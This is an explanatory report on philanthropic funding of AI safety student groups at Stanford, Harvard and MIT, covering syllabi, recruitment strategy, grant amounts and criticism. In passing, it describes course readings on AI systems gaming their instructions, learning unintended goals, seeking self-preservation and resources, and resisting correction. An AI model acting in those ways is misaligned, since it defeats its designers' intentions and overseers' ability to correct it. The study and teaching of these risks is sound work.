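# Philanthropic funding of AI safety student groups at elite universities

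## What the groups do and why philanthropists pay for them

AI safety student groups are university clubs whose members study how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. They run reading groups, invite speakers, hold retreats and help members find research positions. Since about 2020, a few foundations and wealthy donors have paid for much of this at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and many other universities because they hope some of the students will go on to work on the problem for a living. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half.

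### The ideas involved

AI safety, as these groups use the term, is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its core technical problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers intended rather than something that merely looked like it during training. For instance, if engineers train a video site's software to maximize viewing time, it may learn to serve ever more extreme videos. People in the field worry that far more capable systems could fail in the same way and might also resist correction.

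An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A Stanford freshman class on existential risks covers AI alongside pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear winter. The student groups mostly present AI as an existential risk that could cause mass death or loss of human control. They spend less time on harms AI already causes, such as bias and surveillance, and many of their critics object to that choice.

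Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. In its early years it urged graduates to take high-paying jobs and donate their money to causes such as mosquito nets for malaria-stricken countries. AI became a higher priority later. Many members believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Post described longtermism more harshly, as putting people who might live millions of years from now ahead of present-day suffering, but the milder form of the view does not require that.

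People often hold the four ideas together, but they can hold some without the others. Bergal and Zabel, two staff members of the foundation Open Philanthropy who explained its student programs in a 2022 post, make this point. Zabel wrote that many people already feel that human extinction would be extremely bad and worth preventing if it might plausibly happen within a century, "no fancy philosophy needed". So a student can join an AI safety group without accepting longtermism or even having heard of effective altruism.

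### Clubs, professors and outside nonprofits

Press accounts tend to run together several kinds of organization that differ a good deal in who runs them and how much they spend.

EA student groups cover all of the movement's causes, from global poverty and animal welfare to pandemics and AI, while AI safety student groups deal only with AI. Many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Columbia University Effective Altruism, for example, ran its own AI safety reading group.

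The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which began in May 2020, is a collaboration between faculty and students rather than a student club. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, its work has included a ten-week summer research program and several reading groups, one of them on AI safety. Elsewhere, off-campus nonprofits provide support. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative works with the Harvard and MIT groups, and Kairos, which started in 2024, supports groups in many countries. According to its *Pathfinder Fellowship* site, Kairos also offers its groups fiscal sponsorship through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, meaning that a registered nonprofit holds and spends money for a club that is not a legal entity.

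The Post put Open Philanthropy's spending on a pipeline of AI safety talent at nearly half a billion dollars. That total included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research grants, so it is no guide to what a student club spends.

### One student's route

A computer science undergraduate usually first hears about an AI safety group through an email or a message from a friend. At Stanford in September 2022, an organizer emailed student mailing lists offering free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The Harvard and MIT organizers posted to the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced math and computing classes and asked well-connected members to message their friends. They pitched alignment as an interesting technical problem first and an ethical cause second, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022).

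Students who like the introduction then apply for an introductory fellowship, an unpaid reading group that follows a set syllabus for several weeks. Numbers fall quickly after students apply. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups had more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote their account near the end of term.

Those who stay may become core members, who meet weekly to read new research and may lead a reading group. Funders have encouraged clubs to concentrate on these members. Bergal wrote that groups would generally do better with a small core and many good discussions than by focusing mostly on attracting more people. Organizers also spend time on private conversations. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* calls one-to-one talks "probably your most underused tool" and says that reading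 blogs is not enough to make someone abandon a default career.

The next step is often a retreat, a residential event of a few days that is usually free for students. The Harvard and MIT groups held two that first autumn, for 85 people in all, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, the research nonprofit Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. A student could spend a weekend with possible employers and a possible funder a few weeks after a first reading group.

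Students then move on to research and, for some, a job. Twenty students at Harvard and MIT were paired with research mentors in the same term, but the program started late and most of them did little research before it ended. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes study groups at Georgia Tech that work through the material of an engineering course for would-be alignment researchers. Eight people had joined, and most of them planned to do alignment research full time after graduating. National programs such as SPAR, a research training program that Kairos now runs, take students from many campuses.

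### The common syllabus

Much of what students read in the introductory weeks derives from a single document that Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled in early 2021 for Effective Altruism Cambridge, in England. The AI discussion group there had been losing keen newcomers because it gave them no introductory background. The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. It ran online, and its summer 2021 round had 168 participants. BlueDot, an organization that spun out of the Cambridge group, later took over the course, which was renamed AI Safety Fundamentals.

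Ngo aimed the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* at people with a wide range of backgrounds. A typical week involved about two hours of reading, followed by a 90-minute discussion among four to six students and a facilitator. According to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, the whole course took about 30 hours over eight weeks.

In the late 2021 version of the course, for example, students in the week on goals and misalignment read a collection of cases in which AI systems found loopholes in their instructions, and a paper on why a system might learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They also read a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that almost any goal would give a powerful system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and part of a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The week's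 reading takes just under two hours. Roughly the first half of the course sets out the case for concern, and most of the rest covers technical remedies, with one week on governance and a project at the end.

The course argues for a thesis and does not survey the full range of views on AI and society. But when a participant from the first round pointed out that the revised readings assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, Ngo changed one of the readings.

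Campus groups adapted the course. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, by the Harvard and MIT organizers, recommends eight two-hour meetings with all the reading done in the room, because the organizers found that this led to better discussions. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was passing both versions on to organizers elsewhere. On its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page, the Harvard group, AISST, promises dinner and no work between meetings. The spring 2026 syllabus of MIT's group, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, keeps the old name and much of the old order but opens with current trends in AI capabilities. Northwestern's group says on its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* page that its course concentrates on catastrophic risks because the organizers think them "neglected relative to their scale".

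### Who has paid

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been the largest funder on campus. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of its money. It gave the faculty initiative at Stanford $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. From 2022 it also paid student organizers directly for their time and their groups' expenses, until it handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* page puts these payments at about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, which includes money for EA and other groups as well as AI safety groups.

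The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant evaluations for a few donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Its campus money has gone mostly to institutions that support student groups. It gave $125,000 to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to the initiative's EA Forum page. In its 2026 round, it recommended $496,000 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and $329,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

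EA Funds, which makes grants in effective altruism's main cause areas, gave the Stanford initiative $60,000. Its Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund also supported university groups, but later stopped most of these grants and referred applicants to Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. A third-party copy of its public grants, *ftx grants*, lists $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students, and $30,000 for six months' salary for someone to support Harvard students interested in the world's most pressing problems. It also lists $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism to spend on conferences, student groups and online resources, but does not give the student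 groups' share.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that builds the movement, paid organizers at selected universities until 2022. When it ended those programs, *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* directed the organizers to Open Philanthropy. CEA continued to cover group expenses and help start new EA groups.

Some of these funders share a source of money, so a club with grants from two organizations might well have been drawing on one fortune. Open Philanthropy also funded the Centre's work with groups, giving about $710,000 in October 2023 according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF)*. Some of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was Moskovitz's.

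### Why spend it on students

Funders argue that the field is short of people. Zabel wrote in 2022 that longtermist projects had abundant money but few people motivated to work on them. Students, unlike established researchers, are still choosing their careers, so a course or a friendship at 19 can redirect decades of work. Open Philanthropy also had survey evidence that people in the field credited student groups with helping them enter it.

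The case for funding also depends on few students coming across the subject on their own. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the Post that the theoretical risks of AI were not getting enough attention from others, partly because people thought them speculative. If all this is right, and if one more capable researcher is worth a great deal, then a club that produces even one or two is worth almost any amount it could spend.

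Zabel gave another reason for backing AI safety groups alongside EA groups. Most people then working on longtermist projects had arrived through EA-style philosophical reasoning, and they had built a recruiting path like their own. She thought someone who came fresh to the evidence about AI would probably just tell relevant people about AI instead. She added that outsiders might find it less odd for an AI group to pay its organizers well, since they associate AI with a high-paying industry.

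The claim that students don't hear about the subject is probably now the weakest part of this argument. It was reasonable in early 2022, but by May 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a Stanford organizer was overhearing students discuss AI safety in the halls of the computer science building, and the department had a class on alignment planned. The shortage of trained people could still persist, since students need more than awareness of a problem to be able to work on it.

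Critics describe the same facts as recruitment to a doctrine. They say donors with a settled view of AI used money to steer undergraduates toward that view and the careers that go with it; the Post wrote of tech philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students". That charge holds only if the students heard mainly one side, or if the money and attention swayed them where the arguments did not. Showing that the funders had a purpose is not enough, since most educational philanthropy has one.

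Organizers and funders reply that these are ordinary clubs, mostly with small budgets, that teach a neglected subject to people who are free to leave. The Harvard and MIT numbers suggest that many do. But ordinary clubs do not usually have leaders paid by a foundation or retreats attended by employers' staff, so the comparison needs checking campus by campus.

An organizer at the University of Southern California, replying to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, reported that "a good chunk" of the members there were still not convinced that AGI posed an existential risk this century. The organizer planned to spend somewhat more time on the argument in the next syllabus.

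## Stanford: a faculty initiative and a student group with a published recruitment plan

Two Stanford professors were teaching AI as one of several threats to humanity before the campus had an AI safety group. The student who founded the group published his plan for it.

### From a freshman course to an initiative

Around 2018 Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who studies epidemics, wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change who was about to move to Stanford. Though they had never met, Luby asked whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction, and Edwards immediately said yes. By spring 2020 the course was in its second year and had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). It covered nuclear war, climate change, natural and artificial plagues, and uncontrollable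 AI. The professors did not treat COVID-19 as a global catastrophe. Luby's examples of catastrophes short of extinction included the end of all science and art, "with no hope of recovery".

Open Philanthropy was already funding Luby and Edwards's work when they launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) within the university's institute for international studies on May 15, 2020. Its *Stanford University* grant page records $250,000 in December 2019 for the two to add student research and a speaker series.

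SERI's first offer to undergraduates was a $7,500 stipend for a summer project. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund between 10 and 20 of them, or $75,000 to $150,000 in all. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal, and scores of them did. Most proposed work on subjects other than AI, including nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change.

Accounts differ on who founded SERI. Stanford EA, the university's effective altruism group, now says in its manifesto, "We founded SERI." In 2020, Luby thought that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted the professors, and that Open Philanthropy had also approached him. He meant Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the EA group's president, who helped design the summer program. The Stanford Daily later amended its article to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not connected the professors with the foundation's money.

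Jeyapragasan's *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) probably gives the fairest account. He wrote that students had started and run most of SERI's programming, but could not have done it without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. The December 2019 grant fits that account, since the professors had a course, a plan and a funder five months before the launch.

Some of that labor was paid. Jeyapragasan had a community-building grant and estimated that he spent about 40 hours a week on effective altruism (EA) while finishing a master's degree. He judged his EA group largely by how many members were deeply involved in the movement and were planning careers around doing the most good. He thought the group had taken about ten people from knowing little about EA to being very dedicated. SERI was a university program with professors in charge, but the students who ran much of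 it had come from this group.

After the first $250,000, Open Philanthropy gave SERI a two-year grant of $1.5 million, which Good Ventures dates to January 2021. SERI had received about $1.9 million in total by June 2022, including smaller grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds that are listed on the EA Forum.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended SERI in 2021. It argued that a university's prestige mattered because administrators at top universities copy one another, so a success at Stanford could lead others to start similar programs. It also said that SERI wanted $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and another $100,000 toward the salary of Edwards, who had no tenured post and depended on grants and gifts. Founders Pledge warned that any effect on students would be slow and hard to measure.

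Edwards evidently did not give way to any pressure he felt to share his donors' priorities. In 2023, after Open Philanthropy had paid for faculty support among other things, he told The Washington Post that he still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. Luby, by contrast, had rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent.

### What became of SERI

SERI grew quickly at first. In 2021 its organizers held an online conference with more than 1,000 attendees from over 50 countries and ran a summer research internship for about 70 people, by Jeyapragasan's count. In 2022 it lent its name to a training program for alignment researchers, SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars. That program, now called MATS, has become much better known than SERI.

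Since then SERI has looked more like an ordinary academic program. It has held a conference or symposium every year from 2023 to 2026. The website menu shown on SERI's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* features undergraduate projects only from the summers of 2020 and 2021, although SERI announced another summer fellowship in April 2022.

The latest symposium took place on April 3, 2026, and in-person registration filled up beforehand. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists eight sessions between the opening and the close. Two have AI in the title, two are about biodefense, and the others cover topics including nuclear and other weapons, energy and public opinion. The symposium presented AI as one danger among several, much as the original course did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, spoke first.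 Students presented posters over lunch while clubs staffed tables.

### The Tree of Life

The student group had a narrower purpose. During the 2021–22 school year Stanford EA held a growing number of AI events, including two retreats (one only partly about alignment), and in spring 2022 its organizers decided to split off a separate group. That year Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science student, set out a strategy for the new group, which he called Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), in *The Tree of Life*. He credited organizers at Georgia Tech and Harvard with many of the ideas, described his confidence as moderate and wrote that much of the plan was educated guesswork.

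He listed seven assumptions and said that someone who disagreed with them might well make a different plan:

1. AI alignment is short of talented people, and more of them would improve the world.
2. Universities have many students who would suit the work, which includes governance, security and operations as well as research.
3. Many of these students are doing something else simply because they have never come across the subject.
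4. EA groups are not the best way to reach them, because the work does not require an EA mindset and EA puts some suitable students off.
5. Other students already care but lack skills, confidence or a mentor, and would do much more with career guides and regular support.
6. One-to-one meetings with someone already involved help a student's career along.
7. Students get more done when they work alongside others and announce their goals to them.

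The plan depends most on the claim that students haven't come across the subject. If most of them had heard the argument and found it unconvincing, a larger mailing list would help little. Mukobi partly defended this claim when he considered whether the field needed a few exceptional people rather than many good ones. He thought exceptional students were going into finance, technology and consulting without hearing about alignment, and that a group that reached more students would miss fewer of the exceptional ones.

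In the first phase of the plan, which Mukobi compared to soil, organizers would build a talent pool by emailing school-wide lists and clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and by asking professors for a few minutes at the start of class. They would do this early in the term, before students filled their schedules.

Mukobi's draft invitation said that transformative AI could arrive within students' lifetimes and be tremendously good or bad, but that "there's a lot of evidence that indicates it will be bad by default". It described alignment as an exciting, growing field that needed students with many kinds of skill, and it offered free food and books. Mukobi called the wording a placeholder and said he would rework it with help. Still, the draft made a confident claim to newcomers about a disputed question. Later in the same post, he acknowledged that some people around the group would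 think alignment not worth working on, but the draft did not mention that view.

His outline for the hour-long session included a recorded talk of about 20 minutes or something similar, a discussion, and a pitch about the field's need for people, but no skeptical speaker. Attendees would be able to sign up for a reading group on the spot with a name and an email address.

The reading groups would use the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses in technical alignment or governance, and would also serve as a test of who was suited to the work. Mukobi expected many students to discover that they did not want to work in AI safety. He was content with that because he did not want to push people into careers that didn't suit them.

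He was more concerned about losing promising students to boredom, busyness or a feeling that they did not belong. Organizers would therefore group people with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting and bring in guest experts. Readers would each enter a question beside their name in a shared spreadsheet, so the group could see who had done the reading.

Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members. Earlier stages tested whether people were suited to the field, but once they were core members the group would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment", Mukobi wrote. They would have regular one-to-one meetings and a weekly working session at which they made pledges to the group. They would also get advice on which classes to take and invitations to retreats for core members only.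 He hoped they would publish experiments or policy research before they graduated.

In the branches, former members working in the field would form a network, coming back to mentor students, speak at events and pass on job openings. Business and law societies do much of this for their members too. The main difference is that a law society usually recruits students who already want to be lawyers.

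Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students the group "counterfactually" steered into alignment careers, meaning students who would otherwise have done something else. He recognized that a head count alone would be a bad target, so he wanted to weigh it against the graduates' skill, the sense of community and the group's reputation on campus. He did not propose to measure whether students understood the arguments better, including students who rejected them.

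### What ten hours a week would buy

Mukobi roughly estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour meetings (two and a half hours) and organize one event (three and a half hours). That would serve 16 readers and five core members, so four organizers could serve 64 readers and 20 core members.

Despite the plan's emphasis on mass outreach, organizers would spend most of their time on the few students who stayed. Each reader accounts for 15 minutes of an organizer's week. A core member gets a half-hour meeting and, if the event is for core members only, another 42 minutes of event planning, nearly five times as much in total.

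The estimate of 20 core members may be too low, because it is based on four organizers putting on four events a week, more than the plan calls for. If they held one between them, they would have time for 21 more half-hour meetings, and the group could support 41 core members. But the figures leave out emails, the introductory session and any preparation for the reading groups, and Mukobi said that most of the critical work came before each term began. The group had dropped the EA label but still had help from EA, and Mukobi advised against the plan for newer communities without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers.

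A reader of Mukobi's EA Forum post raised a different concern. The organizers would presumably be among the most advanced students on campus, so every hour they spent recruiting beginners would delay their own research. Mukobi replied that leading a good discussion also teaches the leader, and that some people who wanted to help were better suited to organizing than to research. He did not recommend that every student serious about AI safety delay their own development to start a group.

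The group might also train people who went on to make AI more powerful. Mukobi thought organizers could reduce this risk by choosing safety-minded students before helping them build skills. He argued that even if the group produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, it would do more good than harm, because safety is the smaller field and each additional person matters more there. His argument depends on a guess that only a small fraction of capabilities work is good enough to speed up progress. That guess is less reassuring if the group recruited the exceptional students he hoped for, since they would be the most likely to do that work.

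### The line about professors

The best-known sentence in *The Tree of Life* is in its section on risks, where Mukobi wrote that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". By "unaligned" he meant professors who did not think alignment was worth working on. The Post quoted the sentence in 2023 and presented this approach as a way to guard against the reputational risks of a field that some people consider sketchy.

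The Post quotes Mukobi accurately but leaves out part of the sentence. In the original, Mukobi made an exception, in parentheses, for asking professors to let organizers speak briefly at the start of a class. Mukobi also wrote that the group would hold back only until it had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until the divide between alignment and capabilities researchers had narrowed. Readers of the Post could easily have thought the policy was permanent.

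The full sentence is still awkward for the group, because Mukobi was willing to ask skeptical professors for access to their students but wanted to put off seeking them out for anything more. Those professors were also the people on campus best able to tell a sophomore what was wrong with the argument. It is understandable that a new club would avoid a fight with the faculty, but its members may hear fewer objections as a result.

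He also planned for SAIA to try to become part of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an established research group, "in order to inherit some of their reputations and connections". Something like this seems to have happened, since the Post reported that SERI sponsored a student AI safety group.

### The plan and the first year

On June 15, 2023, Mukobi added a note to the top of his post. He called the group's first academic year quite successful and said that it had "diverged significantly from some of the plans first laid out here". He did not list the changes but invited readers to contact him for details. The Post's article appeared about three weeks later and described the tree, the funnel and the pipeline without mentioning the note.

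That shows only part of what changed. The group recruited widely at the start of the school year, as planned. But its September 2022 email advertised a student-led seminar for course credit, which was not in the plan. Credit gave students another reason to stay and put the course partly within the university's system.

The email was also more measured than the draft invitation. In the passages the Post quoted, Mukobi wrote that getting AI right could mean "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering" and that failure could bring human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but he did not claim that the bad outcome was more likely. He came closer to the draft in spring 2023, when he told the mailing lists that "you don't get safety by default" and that nobody yet knew how to build it in.

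By that summer about 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. Mukobi's estimate implies that four organizers running two rounds would have had 128 places, so the group seems to have worked at about the scale he intended. The comparison is rough because some students may have dropped out and others may have taken both levels.

SAIA had been giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, but stopped after an old message surfaced in January 2023 in which Bostrom had made racist claims about intelligence and used a slur. Mukobi saw this as Bostrom's failure rather than the movement's. The organizers apparently dropped the book because of its author's conduct, so the decision is little evidence of whether they would have dropped it for weak arguments.

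Mukobi followed the path his plan set out for others. By 2024 he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation and about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, with a focus on the technical side of AI governance. His career is weak evidence that the plan works, since he was already persuaded of the risk from AI when he wrote it. As a sophomore he had cared mostly about animal welfare and doubted that AI could wipe out humanity. He changed his mind after joining Stanford EA and watching AI improve.

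### Leaving out effective altruism

The September email did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Someone who later learned where the group came from might well feel misled, but Mukobi had given sensible reasons for having a club separate from the EA group. Students whom the EA organizers had never met were coming to dinners with AI speakers, and some of them had heard of the EA group's introductory course and decided not to apply. Some EA members had also complained that their group seemed to be only about AI.

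The omission was also partly marketing. He wrote that certain aspects of EA might turn suitable students off, and he wanted to reach them "without the direct EA association". He was not trying to escape the scandal over Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed two months after the email went out.

The email seems to describe the seminar fairly, since the subject was AI and nobody had to accept effective altruism to take part. Mukobi had also published the group's origins under his own name on two public websites, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide them. However, few students attracted by the free tea would have looked there.

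The email was less adequate as an account of who was behind the group. This matters much more to core members who are choosing classes and jobs on the advice of organizers and their professional contacts than to someone attending a 30-minute introduction, because those members need to know where their advisers come from and who pays them. Neither Mukobi's plan nor the Post's article shows whether organizers explained this in person. If they did, the charge of concealment is mostly unfounded.

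The connection is easier to find now. Stanford EA says on its *Stanford Effective Altruism* page that the two groups sometimes collaborate on AI safety events, and SAIA has its own entry in the EA Forum's directory.

### Stanford in 2026

In that entry, Stanford AI Alignment puts careers first. Its mission is to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety", build a community at Stanford and do research. This is recognizably the purpose Mukobi started with, despite any changes he made in the first year.

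It is unclear how much money the group has received. The Post counted the club that SERI sponsors among dozens Open Philanthropy had helped support, but gave no figure for it. One small grant gives a sense of what a Stanford student group might get. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the law school's EA group, which is not an AI safety group, $10,000 over two years for speakers and other activities, according to Longterm Wiki's *Associated Students of Stanford University*. That is $5,000 a year, which is more than the $500 a term that the university's AI institute offered student groups in Stanford HAI's *Introducing HAI Student Affinity Groups*, but far less than the grants to SERI.

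Stanford EA is filling key posts on its board because earlier leaders have left for career opportunities, according to its *Meet the Team* page. The *Stanford Effective Altruism* page on Cardinal Service, the university's public-service site, lists the group as a student service organization.

Students can also learn about AI safety in a regular class, without relying on a club. In autumn 2025 Stanford University offered a course with lectures, quizzes and a final project. It included a session called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype".

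The Stanford Daily covered SERI's launch in some detail and mostly favorably, but it does not appear to have given SAIA similar attention. The sharpest campus criticism comes from Stanford Critical AI, a newer group of students, postdocs and faculty. Its 2026 manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?*, argues that money from AI labs, big technology companies and effective altruist groups has distorted the debate about AI. It says that superintelligence and catastrophic threats get too much attention, at the expense of surveillance, military uses, environmental damage and hidden labor. It calls for governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aviation or electricity. The signatories include undergraduates, two current Stanford professors and Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science there.

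The manifesto does not name SAIA or SERI and contains no evidence of how either has affected students. Its complaint is about which questions get money and attention, which could be right even if every SAIA organizer behaved impeccably. Stanford Critical AI also runs working groups and workshops, so a student who doubts the case for catastrophic risk now has an organized group to join.

No formal complaint against SAIA has come to light, and neither has any action against it by the university.

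## Harvard and MIT: two student groups supported by one outside nonprofit

The Harvard and MIT groups started at about the same time as Stanford's and taught much the same syllabus, but far more is known about their funding. Most of it passed through one nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), and the foundation that funded CBAI published the awards.

### Monday evenings at Harvard

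Harvard undergraduates Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded the Harvard AI Safety Team, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), in spring 2022. The semester before, organizers on campus had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and run reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies individually emailed the people he knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined.

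They met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. Nobody had to prepare, because members spent about half of each meeting reading in silence. The readings included research on the inner workings of language models and on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Davies messaged most members before most meetings and made sure the food was good. He guessed that small things like these explained a fair amount of the group's success.

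After about three months the group had at least 15 active members, and Davies reported that nearly all of them were seriously considering careers in AI safety. This result is less impressive because he had made considering such a career a rough condition for joining. He wanted everyone in the room to take the topic seriously, and he advised other campuses to apply a similar filter even if it left them with about five people.

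Harvard already had effective altruism (EA) groups, but Davies thought a club only for AI safety would have a clearer mission, could include people with different motives and could make a different pitch, based on research. He kept general talk of existential risk to a minimum on the website and in meetings. He thought AI safety was an interesting problem in its own right, and that research experience would help members get technical jobs. He also thought students were more likely to join a group that presented itself as a place for research than one that stressed outreach and training. Yet he described the group's programs as a funnel for producing more safety researchers. The emphasis on research seems to have been sincere, but it was also a recruiting decision.

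One reader of Davies's announcement asked how the group would have fared without the previous semester of outreach. The question was fair because many of the first members had come through the kind of existential-risk programming that the new club played down, and Davies did not really test the research pitch on strangers until the autumn.

### MIT gets its own group

At the start of that autumn term, about 15 students from the two universities were meeting weekly to read papers. By the end of it they had two organizations, including the new MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The joint introductory fellowship filled 13 weekly sections. Most reading group leaders were doctoral students, and nearly all had done research on their group's topic. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them almost full time. Together they worked at least 120 hours a week, three times what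 Mukobi had assumed for a four-organizer group at Stanford.

MIT students dropped out at a significantly higher rate than Harvard students, and the organizers weren't sure why. They suspected the late start, the lack of an office, few friends signing up together, and an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups. They were also so busy with beginners that they didn't start advanced meetings for MAIA's committed members until late in the term. They planned to open a MAIA office in February 2023.

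The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard team had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students, with roughly 50 others in its fellowship. MAIA now says it has hundreds of members and that people from across Boston attend its events. Its faculty advisor is Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has campaigned for years about the dangers of AI.

MAIA also now introduces itself more bluntly, as "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI". In 2022 the organizers of both groups led with the technical puzzle and left the stakes for later. Students now learn what worries the club from its first sentence, though that sentence probably puts off some who are curious but not worried. The older pitch might have attracted them.

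### What the nonprofit does

CBAI is outside both universities, but it came out of the student groups. Its four founders in late 2022 included Davies; Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford EA; and Trevor Levin, a co-president of Harvard's university-wide EA group. When they announced it, Jeyapragasan, Levin and colleagues said they wanted more talented researchers working on risks from AI, and that undergraduates could quickly start doing valuable work.

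MIT's student group, MAIA, calls the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) its parent organization and Harvard's group, AISST, its sister. CBAI describes its role as fiscal sponsorship and administrative support. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program* lists it as a "Model A" sponsor. Under Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which signs the contracts and is responsible for the spending. So a foundation that wants to support AISST gives the money to CBAI, and students don't have to sign leases themselves.

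CBAI also supplies staff. In early 2026 it was looking for a part-time operations associate to support both student groups and its own research programs, including by running the office day to day and handling event logistics. It was also hiring for a more influential post. According to Teal's *Workshops and Events Lead*, a job advertisement, that person would take over the Harvard-MIT AI Safety Workshops, which bring about 40 participants and 10 guests to Essex, Massachusetts, five times each academic year. CBAI wanted to hold eight a year, which would raise the number of places from about 200 to 320, though some students may attend more than once.

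The guests were to come from Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI's safety teams, local universities and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The new employee would invite them, plan the career sessions and lead the selection of participants with AISST and MAIA. This gives CBAI some say in which students spend a weekend with possible employers. The advertisement also mentions monthly networking events and plans to quadruple CBAI's staff during 2026.

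The main benefit of this arrangement for the students is probably continuity. Davies graduated in 2023, and every other organizer will leave within a few years. A permanent nonprofit can keep the office, the list of mentors and the relationship with the funder as the organizers change.

### The grants

The money for the Harvard team's first office went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, not CBAI. Scott and Wall-Feng reported in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a March 2023 Crimson magazine article, that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $250,000 to rent and refurbish an office in Harvard Square for the team for one year. The Crimson counted 35 members that month, during the office's first year, so the grant works out at about $7,100 per member, or $2,900 per person counting the 50 people in the fellowship as well. These figures are rough because other people also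 used the office and some of the money went on refurbishment.

Open Philanthropy also began paying CBAI directly in 2023. The table combines Open Philanthropy's notices with Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records and, for two entries, third-party copies from Longterm Wiki's pages of the same name.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; a student research program at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
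| Undated | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including support for both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for the Harvard team | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organizers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After August 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for organizers of university AI groups | Good Ventures |
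| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office space | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for organizers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Three-day conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members | Longterm Wiki |
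| May 2025 | $350,000 | CBAI's summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy's notices also mention support for CBAI in February and March 2023. The undated $387,741 may have been awarded in one of those months, and the March award may have been for the Harvard lease.

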